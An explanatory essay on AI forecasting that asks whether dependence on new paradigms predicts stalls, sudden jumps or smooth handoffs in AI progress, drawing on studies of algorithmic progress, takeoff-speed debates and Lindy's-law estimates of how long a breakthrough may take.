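# Does dependence on new paradigms predict stalls in AI progress or sudden jumps?

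## What the question is, and three answers to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) advances when developers enlarge and refine existing methods, and occasionally when someone finds a new method that can do what the old ones could not. Many researchers think that improving existing methods will not be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey by AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who left Meta to build a different kind of system, calls large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots)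 a dead end.

Suppose these researchers are right that AI needs discoveries nobody can schedule. People who share this premise draw three different conclusions. Some expect a delay. Others expect a delay and then a sudden rise, because everything except the missing idea will be ready when the idea comes. Still others expect neither, because new methods have tended to appear at about the time progress from the old ones slowed. Their disagreement must therefore come from something other than the premise.

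The premise, paradigm dependence, is the claim that further progress to some stated level needs one or more discoveries that refining present methods will not supply. Without a stated level, no event could count against the claim. The level also matters because someone can believe that today's methods will automate most programming and also that an AI able to run a company unaided needs a new idea.

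### How large a change counts as a new paradigm

A paradigm is a basic method that a field builds on and refines. That definition leaves the size of the method open, and the size turns out to matter more than almost anything else. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the landmark discoveries behind current language models. Five of them are enough to show the difficulty:

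- Neural networks (1950s): webs of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with training.
- Deep learning (about 2010): networks with many layers, large data sets and fast chips.
- The transformer (2017): a network design that relates every word in a passage to the others, and the basis of large language models.
- Training from human feedback (2022): people rate a model's answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer, which turned text predictors into chatbots.
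- Reasoning models (2024): models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, a habit that developers strengthen through reinforcement learning, meaning training by reward.

Counting only neural networks, there has been one paradigm in about seventy years. The last change on the scale of deep learning came some sixteen years ago. Counting every line, three paradigms arrived between 2017 and 2024. So "AI needs a new paradigm" may refer to something that happens once in a lifetime or every few years. The AAAI survey has the same ambiguity, since a respondent in early 2025 could have counted reasoning models as "current approaches" or as part of the new paradigm still to come.

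Alexander suggests treating the list as an evolutionary tree and asking which ancestor AGI and today's language models will share. On his account, LeCun expects AGI to branch off within deep learning but before the language model, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Marcus's is the larger departure, but Alexander thinks even that would delay AGI less than people suppose.

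### Three curves

Picture a graph with years along the bottom and some measure of capability up the side, rising at 10 points a year. Then the current method begins to tire. (The numbers here are invented, to keep the shapes apart.)

On the **stall** reading, the curve flattens to perhaps 1 point a year. A stall is a period in which a stated measure of capability rises much more slowly than its earlier trend. If somebody makes the discovery six years later, growth resumes at about 10 points a year from the level already reached, so the curve never returns to its old trend line. LeCun comes near this view, and so does François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Voss reports that Chollet has argued that the industry's emphasis on language models set AGI back by five to ten years.

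The **stall-then-jump** reading starts with the same flat stretch, but after the discovery the curve goes nearly vertical, gaining perhaps 100 points within a year and overshooting the old trend line. Nick Bostrom raised the possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writing that AI "might leapfrog from below to radically above human level" if one key insight eludes programmers for a long time. Steven Byrnes expects something like this. In his essay *Foom and doom 1* (2025), he predicts a paradigm unlike language models, and most of the work of developing it would go into making it relevant at all.

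In a **handoff**, the new paradigm takes over as the old one fades, and the overall trend shows little or no break. The successor starts as a small, unimpressive line of research below the main curve. It then improves faster as the old method levels off, and afterward a reader of the graph might not be able to tell where the change happened. Alexander's earlier essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's phrase for this, "stacked sigmoids". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Alexander now expects a handoff if language models ever stop improving, with a few months of confusion in between. Gwern warns that progress stops when the next sigmoid fails to appear. Predicting a handoff therefore assumes that successors turn up reliably, which the pattern of stacked curves doesn't guarantee.

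A fourth shape, a change of slope, can be mistaken for a jump. The curve starts rising at a new rate, without a sudden step. After a few years, the gap from the old trend can be as large as one left by a jump, but it opens gradually, so people have years to notice it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved from one of these answers to another while keeping the premise. In June 2025 he called continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning from its work, as an employee does) a huge bottleneck, and he expected a large discontinuity in the value of models once somebody solved it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he instead expected partial solutions first, and then another five to ten years of improvement before models learned as well as people do.

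### Date, uncertainty and speed

People who debate this question often conflate when a discovery will arrive, how uncertain that date is, and how fast things change once it arrives.

"Nobody can schedule a breakthrough" means that the date is uncertain, but people often hear it as meaning that the date is far off. An unpredictable discovery can easily come early. Its hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the average wait is 1/*h* years. With *h* at 0.1, the average wait is ten years, but there is a one-in-four chance that the discovery comes within three years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than twenty-three.

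Speed is a separate question, because the hazard rate doesn't determine how much or how quickly capability rises when the wait ends. The most important stretch of the curve, from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, is usually called takeoff. Alexander reports a test from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff. Takeoff counts as gradual if world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff was fast. The result doesn't depend on whether takeoff begins in 2028 or 2068.

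A long wait can therefore precede a fast takeoff, and a short wait can precede a slow one. Predictions of a stall concern the years before the discovery, and predictions of a jump concern the months after it, so both can be right. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel opened an essay on why AGI is not imminent with a saying from the economist Rudiger Dornbusch, to the effect that things take longer than people expect and then happen faster. The wait may even help cause the jump, if useful resources accumulate in the meantime.

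### What the vertical axis measures

Whether a period contains a stall or a jump depends on how progress is measured, so the common measures need explaining.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. In pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, prediction error falls with compute along a regular curve, and the formula for that curve is a scaling law. A simple form is

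error = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the removable error, and removing 11% of what is left takes ten times as much again.

Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do. Gwern's comment in Alexander's essay argues this using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The error had been falling smoothly for years, but nobody could have said beforehand at which value the model would stop being a toy. One measure can therefore improve smoothly while another changes abruptly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff, relies heavily on this argument. Christiano replies that critics should name a measure they care about, and he will predict gradual progress on that one too.

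Most people use benchmarks instead, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from a superb one when both score 100%. Models now pass through the range between those scores so fast that no single benchmark can show a long trend.

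Epoch's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores through an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Because models overlap on some tests, the fit can compare two models that were never given the same test. Epoch AI set the arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a gain of 10 points is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index has the weaknesses of the tests it combines, above all that developers can tune models to well-known tests.

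The evaluation group METR's time horizon has more natural units. METR gives a model many tasks, records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of that time. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance is 50%, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The highest estimates are imprecise. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

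AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. By this measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts excludes cases in which a measure starts from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand, for example, would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand.

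By this yardstick, a long enough stall will make almost any recovery look like a jump. In the invented graph above, a step of 100 points is worth ten years of progress at the rate before the stall and a hundred years at the rate during it. AI Impacts acknowledges that choosing which past trend to extrapolate takes judgment, and it is safer to give both figures. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on this dispute, observes that a very steep but continuous rise looks like a step from a distance, so a measure updated once a year will show jumps that a monthly one would not.

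### Why the question became pressing

For several years the simplest forecast in AI was that more pretraining would give better models, and it kept coming true. But the scaling law has diminishing returns. Each equal proportional gain takes ten times as much pretraining as the last, so eventually the next tenfold increase is too expensive or there isn't enough text for it.

By early 2025 the returns looked small. GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, came out in February. In Epoch AI's figures, it scored about 11 ECI points above the GPT-4 of two years earlier and about 5 points below o1, a reasoning model already on sale. In November Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research.

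People who believe AI progress depends on new paradigms can cite this episode as support, because progress from the old method slowed, as they had predicted, and it took a new method to restore it. Their opponents can cite it too, because the new method already existed. The debate is now about whether progress from reinforcement learning will slow too, and what happens if it does.

### What the answer turns on

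The three readings differ on four points. The first is lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* models both sides of the takeoff debate as random arrivals of discoveries, which are frequent and small in Christiano's view and rare and large in Yudkowsky's. If Christiano is right, one missing discovery barely affects overall progress, so there would be neither a stall nor a sudden jump.

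If progress is lumpy, whether it appears to stall depends on the length of the wait between paradigms. Most graphs wouldn't show a gap of six months, but a gap of fifteen years would appear as a stall on any of them.

While a field waits for a new method, it may build up an overhang, which is a stock of computing power, data or skills that the method could use at once. If the overhang is large, a late discovery has a bigger effect than an early one would have, but if there is none, the wait only delays progress.

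The last factor is how strong the new method is when it arrives. Researchers express this as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the new method reduces the computing power needed to match the old one. Epoch AI estimates that software improvements together cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, so a method with an initial gain of 36 would equal two years of ordinary software progress, and one with a gain of 1.5 would equal a few months. Some gains also grow with the amount of compute used, so a method of this kind would look minor in a small trial and show its full strength only when run at the largest scale.

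## Whether AI progress comes from a few large discoveries

Dependence on new paradigms would lead to a stall, or a stall followed by a jump, only if AI progress comes mostly from a few large discoveries. For years, people argued about whether it does, mainly using evidence from other technologies and from single impressive programs. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure how much of the progress in language models comes from large discoveries.

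### Hanson's case for many small advances

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that AI progress is no lumpier than other innovation. In a March 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he cited a large literature which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, with occasional exceptions such as nuclear weapons. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gave the example of locomotives, where the biggest steps in the best locomotive's speed or energy efficiency make up a small part of the total rise since about 1800. He said that large ideas do turn up, but they usually need many small matching ideas before they work, which spreads their effect over time. He still called very lumpy technical advances rare in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), and AI Impacts agrees that large discontinuities in technology seem uncommon.

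Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Bigger advances attract more citations, so in a field that advances by rare leaps, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of them. But when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines follow the same curve, which is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Hanson expected recent machine learning to follow it too. In a reply to readers on Overcoming Bias, he argued that published papers are enough for the test, since people who call recent progress lumpy point to published results.

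Hanson added a possible objection to the post, that citations may track an advance's rank within its field and not its size. Every field has a best paper of the year, and researchers might cite it about equally often whether it was slightly better than the rest or a thousand times better. Hanson thought this would be surprising, but a simple difference between fields may be enough to produce a similar problem. Suppose two fields have identical citation curves, in which the natural logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1 and the most cited 1% of papers get about 9% of all citations. If value is proportional to citations in one field and to the cube of citations in the other, the top 1% hold about 9% of the value in the first field and 75% in the second. Papers also gain citations partly because they already have many, so the common curve may reflect academics' citation habits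 more than how fields advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for the opposing view, that a few large discoveries drive AI progress. This 2017 program used none of what people had learned about Go, yet it played better than its predecessors. Hanson answered that one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two big advances in a row would count for more. His answer is sound if the estimate already allows for rare, very large advances. But such an estimate also allows for one before AGI, and one is enough for the argument that progress depends on new paradigms.

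A reader of Hanson's post used the first nuclear bomb to raise a different problem. Many small improvements went into the bomb, and together they raised the maximum yield from zero to 22 kilotons, though each one alone would have left it at zero. Small ideas can therefore produce an abrupt change in performance if none of them works without the others.

### Whether small steps can reach a new design

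Another argument for lumpiness is that inventors have nothing like a genome or a neural network to adjust in small steps. Evolution makes small changes to a genome, and training makes small changes to a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Both can go a long way through steps that each improve on the last. But gradually improving carriages would not have produced an airplane, and nobody reached the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. Some people conclude that AGI will come from a line of research now out of favor, and that gradual changes to language models will never produce it.

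The usual reply is that separate steps can still add up to a smooth curve if they are small and numerous. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 distinct innovations cut the training time 15-fold, an average speedup of about 14% each. They touched nearly every part of the system, and Steven Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that one 9% speedup came from installing a newer version of the underlying software library. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that frontier AI companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times. It takes about 13 improvements of the smallest kind to equal one of the largest, but Amodei doesn't give their frequencies, so his account doesn't show which kind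 contributes more.

The argument about airplanes is also about designs, whereas stalls and jumps concern performance. A new design may start out worse than the old one and replace it only once it is slightly better. Performance then continues smoothly even though the new design didn't develop from the old one.

### Where the gains in language models came from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the total gain from better methods in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a scaling law to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, assuming that methods improve at a steady annual rate. The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A later version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. At the central rate, the compute needed would have fallen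 by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Because such reductions multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where 7.2 is about 20% of the total reduction of 22,000, or nearly two years of average progress. On these figures, the best-known invention in the field was one contribution among many. However, a model that assumes a steady rate of progress can't be used to identify large individual advances, and no comparison in the data showed a reduction of even 10,000 times. Ho and colleagues also warned that some innovations might be worth more at larger scales.

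Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a modern model with an older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same error. They tested a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal signals at a manageable size saved the most, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44. Other changes saved less.

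The savings also overlapped. Four changes made since 2017 would have produced a 3.55-fold saving if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they produced only a 1.33-fold saving. Gundlach and colleagues then compared the modern transformer with the earlier standard design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text in order and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine does worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each part contributed.

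The total rises to about 76 times after adding generous published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

To explain it, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and treated the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). A model that uses the new method and compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches one that uses the old method and compute *C*. If *f*(*C*) is constant, the improvement is scale-invariant, and one small experiment reveals its full value. If *f*(*C*) grows with *C*, the improvement is scale-dependent. The post-2017 changes turned out to be nearly scale-invariant as a group, with a gain below 10 times in total. The transformer itself was scale-dependent. Their fitted curves for the removable part of the error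 were

LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)  
modern transformer: 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

so ten times the compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's removable error and 19% of a transformer's. The gain of 7.9 times at small scale grows to about 77 at the compute of 2017. At the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, it reaches 352, even for an older-style transformer with a poor balance between model size and training text.

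Correcting that balance was the other scale-dependent change. A rule published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 told developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and text should grow equally. The reconstruction up to 2023 looks like this:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
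|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes together | 2.6× | 12% |
| All | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is lower than 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think this gap could come from data, many small innovations they didn't test, or errors in their exponents.

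### Why a large discovery can look like a change of slope

A simplified example shows how such a large discovery could cause so little visible jump in progress. Suppose labs use ten times more compute every two years, and a new method only matches the old one at the amount of compute used in year 0. Suppose its advantage then doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, which is close to what the published fits imply for an early transformer over an LSTM.

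| Year | Compute used | Advantage of the new method | Old-method compute needed to match it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1× | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2× | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 4× | 400 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 8× | 8,000 |

If a lab switches in year 0, its progress, measured in old-method compute, speeds up from tenfold to twentyfold every two years, without a sudden jump. An analyst who compares its models with the old method will measure algorithmic progress of about 41% a year, even though nobody has invented anything since year 0.

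But if nobody finds the method until year 6, the first lab to switch gains the full factor of 8 at once, equal to about 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. Whether the graph shows a bend or a step depends only on when the method is found.

The Chinchilla correction is an example of a gain that grew with scale. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the better rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at the 2023 scale and about 18 at 10^24 operations. Byrnes suggests that the mistake survived until 2022 partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large.

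The transformer appears to have brought a sudden gain, followed by faster progress. Training compute has historically grown 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth, while Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2-fold equals about a year and a half. They also tested for a lasting change in the rate of progress and found that methods improved markedly faster after the start of 2017 than before. With other cutoff years, the later rate was usually only slightly faster, so they saw no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though their test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

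Scale dependence also undermines the usual annual figures for software progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with the same design. The series improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2 times. Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold annual gain has the same problem, because Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assumed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that improvements don't depend on scale. Even with that assumption, their range was 1 to 50.

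### How far to trust the reconstruction

In these experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained models with up to 29 million parameters, then extrapolated far beyond that scale to get the 2023 figures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the fit fixed at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, so their majority share is better supported than the size of the total. Even that finding could weaken if someone found a better way to tune large LSTMs, which few researchers have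 studied.

There may also be more than two such changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant twofold gain.

Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models as much as using about ten times more pretraining compute, which would make it another large advance. They measured only prediction error on a fixed body of text. Fogelson, a co-author, has stressed that this is different from performance on useful tasks, and that they don't claim data accounts for the remaining gap.

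### The part that comes from data

The strongest evidence for another source of progress concerns data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from pages linked on Reddit to text selected by trained classifiers from a much larger part of the web. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains again overlapped. Their combined effect was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44.

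This contradicts the reconstruction less than it seems to. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison excludes the largest discovery. Gundlach and colleagues held the text fixed, so they couldn't detect gains from better text. Both studies cover changes to model design after the transformer, and both find modest gains from them. Byrnes likewise guesses that core learning methods have improved by perhaps 10 times since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

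Work on data looks more like the innovation Hanson describes. It consists largely of collecting, extracting, filtering and mixing text, though nobody has divided the 12-fold gain among individual ideas. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that data work drives most of the measured gains, and companies spend billions of dollars a year on it. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which data work could explain but scale-dependent methods can't.

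The 12-fold figure may not hold for large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. They also think better model design mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible, which a comparison at 10^19 operations would not show.

### What this degree of lumpiness implies

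Improvements in model design have been very lumpy, and improvements in data probably much less so. Compute also grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, by Ho and colleagues' estimate. The transformer, the largest discovery of the decade, probably supplied between 8% and 27% of the growth in what pretraining could achieve. The higher figure comes from adding the growth in compute to the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, and the lower one from using Ho and colleagues' own estimates. A missing discovery of that size would matter, but progress would more likely slow down than stop as long as compute and data kept improving. The transformer may also have made the growth in compute worthwhile, in which case its true share was larger.

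This much lumpiness is compatible with either a stall or a jump, because the size of a discovery doesn't determine when people find it. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent method has more impact if it arrives late, but also becomes easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by perhaps 100 times, and researchers could hardly have missed it. As compute grows, researchers would therefore tend to find such a method before the largest possible jump had built up. But they may also discard it early because it looks ordinary in a small-scale test. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025) that the largest past advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. If compute stopped growing, such methods could remain hidden, and progress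 would stall with no jump afterward.

Byrnes takes the same history as modest support for his view that a future paradigm would improve very quickly. He reasons that if the transformer accounted for most of the gain and years of refinement added only about a factor of 10, then a field gets close to a method's limit soon after finding it. He expects the new paradigm not to rely on training data, so the slow work on text that Patel and Han measured would not hold it back.

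Lumpiness does directly affect how predictable the date of AGI is. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson imagined that AGI is two centuries away on average. If it depended on a single discovery that was equally likely in any year, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving next year. If it depended on many small steps, it would take about two centuries, give or take 10%. For *n* equal steps in sequence, each with a constant hazard rate, the standard deviation of the total wait is 1/√*n* of its average. With the same average wait, the standard deviation is therefore 10% of the average for a hundred steps, which matches Hanson's figure, and 100% for a single step.

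## How long the wait for a discovery should last

Hanson's comparison takes the average wait as given, but anyone who thinks AI needs a new paradigm has to estimate that average from a handful of past discoveries. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law to calculate a one-in-four chance that a discovery as large as deep learning arrives within about five years. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only one discovery, and people who expect a long delay often think AI needs several.

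### Lindy's law

According to Lindy's law, if something has lasted *a* years so far, the median estimate is that it will last another *a* years. Here, the thing that has lasted is the period without a comparable discovery. The chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

P(wait ≤ *t*) = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer appeared nine years ago. For another discovery of that size, *a* is 9, the median wait is nine years, and the chance of a discovery reaches 25% after three years, because 3/(9 + 3) = 0.25. For a discovery the size of deep learning, *a* is 16, the median wait is sixteen years, and the chance reaches 25% after 5.3 years. Alexander notes that people who expect language models to become AGI without a new paradigm tend to think it will take about three to five years. He concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to assume AGI is indefinitely far away.

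The same formula allows very long waits. With *a* at 9, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. The average wait is infinite, because the chance of still waiting shrinks so slowly that its sum over all future years has no limit. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, argues that the necessary discoveries could easily take many decades. The formula is compatible with both that claim and Alexander's.

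The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains where such a curve could come from. Suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, with every value from zero to some maximum equally likely. A year without a discovery is more likely if the rate is low, so each such year makes low rates more credible. Ord shows that averaging over the possible rates gives Lindy's law in the long run. The expected wait can therefore grow even if the search doesn't become harder.

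The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula by assuming that an observer sees a thing at a random moment in its life. There is then a 95% chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Ord reports that Gott tested this on 44 Broadway plays, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the predicted range. But for a paradigm that has gone nine years without a successor, the predicted remaining wait is anywhere from twelve weeks to 351 years.

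In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander recommends the law only to people who know nothing about the process. Ord warns that any further knowledge changes the estimate. The assumption that people ask at a random moment is also doubtful, as *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* acknowledges about its own forecast. People may be more likely to ask about the next paradigm when the current one seems to be slowing down.

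### How the estimate changes with more of the record

In 2018, when the transformer was one year old, Lindy's law gave a 50% chance of another discovery of that size within a year. This seems far too high. The forecaster Tom Davidson found a similar fault in 2021, when he estimated the date of AGI for Open Philanthropy. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which is essentially Lindy's law applied to separate attempts. He counted each year since 1956 as a failed attempt and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejected this figure because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. When he assumed a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the result fell to 4%.

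If the first-year chance is 1/*X* and *n* years have passed without success, the simplest version of his method gives

P(wait ≤ *t*) = *t* / (*X* + *n* − 1 + *t*)

Two discoveries of roughly the transformer's size or larger have come since 2010, so 1 in 10 is a plausible first-year chance for the next one. On that assumption, after nine years without one, the chance of a discovery reaches 25% within another six years and 50% within another eighteen, which doubles both of Alexander's waits.

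Other ways of using the record shorten the wait. Alexander's list contains three advances since deep learning took off in 2010. Suppose discoveries arrive at a constant rate and the forecaster starts with no idea of its scale. After *n* discoveries in *T* years, the chance of still waiting *t* years from now is

(*T* / (*T* + *t*))^*n*

Three discoveries in sixteen years give a median wait of 4.2 years for the next one and an average wait of eight. Lindy's law is the same calculation with one discovery in *a* years, and its average wait is infinite because it uses so little evidence.

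These methods put the chance of a discovery within three years at 14% (Davidson's formula), 25% (Lindy's law) and 40% (the count of three). The 40% estimate is based on a count that includes much smaller advances than the transformer, so it applies only if AGI needs nothing bigger than reasoning models. Uncertainty about the size of the missing discovery therefore matters at least as much as the choice of formula.

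### When AI needs several discoveries

Steve Newman, a software engineer, made the case for several discoveries in Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* in late 2024. He argued that people test AI on neatly packaged tasks with clear answers, and so overlook work that AI cannot yet attempt, such as managing a room of third-graders or troubleshooting a failing team. He compared AI to a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming and seems ready to win everything, but has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate.

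Newman's main example was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He considered its long chains of reasoning the biggest advance in AI intelligence in the previous 20 months, and they had required a new training approach, not just more scale. He expected more breakthroughs like it. He also thought researchers might not be able to identify the next obstacles until they reached the limits of the current method. If so, the discoveries have to come one at a time, because nobody can start looking for the next one until the last one is in use.

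We can see how this affects the wait by assuming that each discovery has a constant hazard rate of 1/9 a year, the rate Lindy's law implies for the year ahead when *a* is 9.

| What AI needs | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 9 years | Average wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any one of three alternatives | 63% | 95% | 3 years |
| One particular discovery | 28% | 63% | 9 years |
| Two in series | 4.5% | 26% | 18 years |
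| Three, all sought at once | 2.3% | 25% | 16.5 years |
| Three in series | 0.5% | 8% | 27 years |

The date also becomes less certain. For one discovery, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about 1 to 21 years, and for three in series it runs from about 10 to 48. If the rate is unknown but the same for every discovery, Lindy's formula for *n* discoveries in series becomes

P(all within *t*) = (*t* / (*a* + *t*))^*n*

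If AI needs two discoveries, Alexander's 25% chance within three years then becomes a 25% chance within nine years, and if it needs three, within fifteen. He calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait, but that can hold only if AI needs a single discovery.

The number of remaining discoveries is hard to establish. A reader of Newman's essay objected that a model could troubleshoot a team if it had access to the team's messages and the authority to act, so some of the listed tasks may not need a new method. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models now complete software tasks that take a professional a full day, but still struggle with complex real-world work. Newman's examples also vary in size. In 2023 he expected a number of advances on the level of the transformer, but in his 2024 essay he called for more advances like o1, which have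 come more often than advances on the level of the transformer.

Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasting at Epoch AI, told Patel in 2025 that AI had gained a major new capability about once every three years. At that rate, the chance of three more, one after another, within nine years is 58%, not 8%. However, each of these gains had come with roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute, and Besiroglu thought only three or four more tenfold increases were affordable. If the rate of gains depends on compute, that is enough for about one more major capability. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, by his colleague Erdil (2025), gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work.

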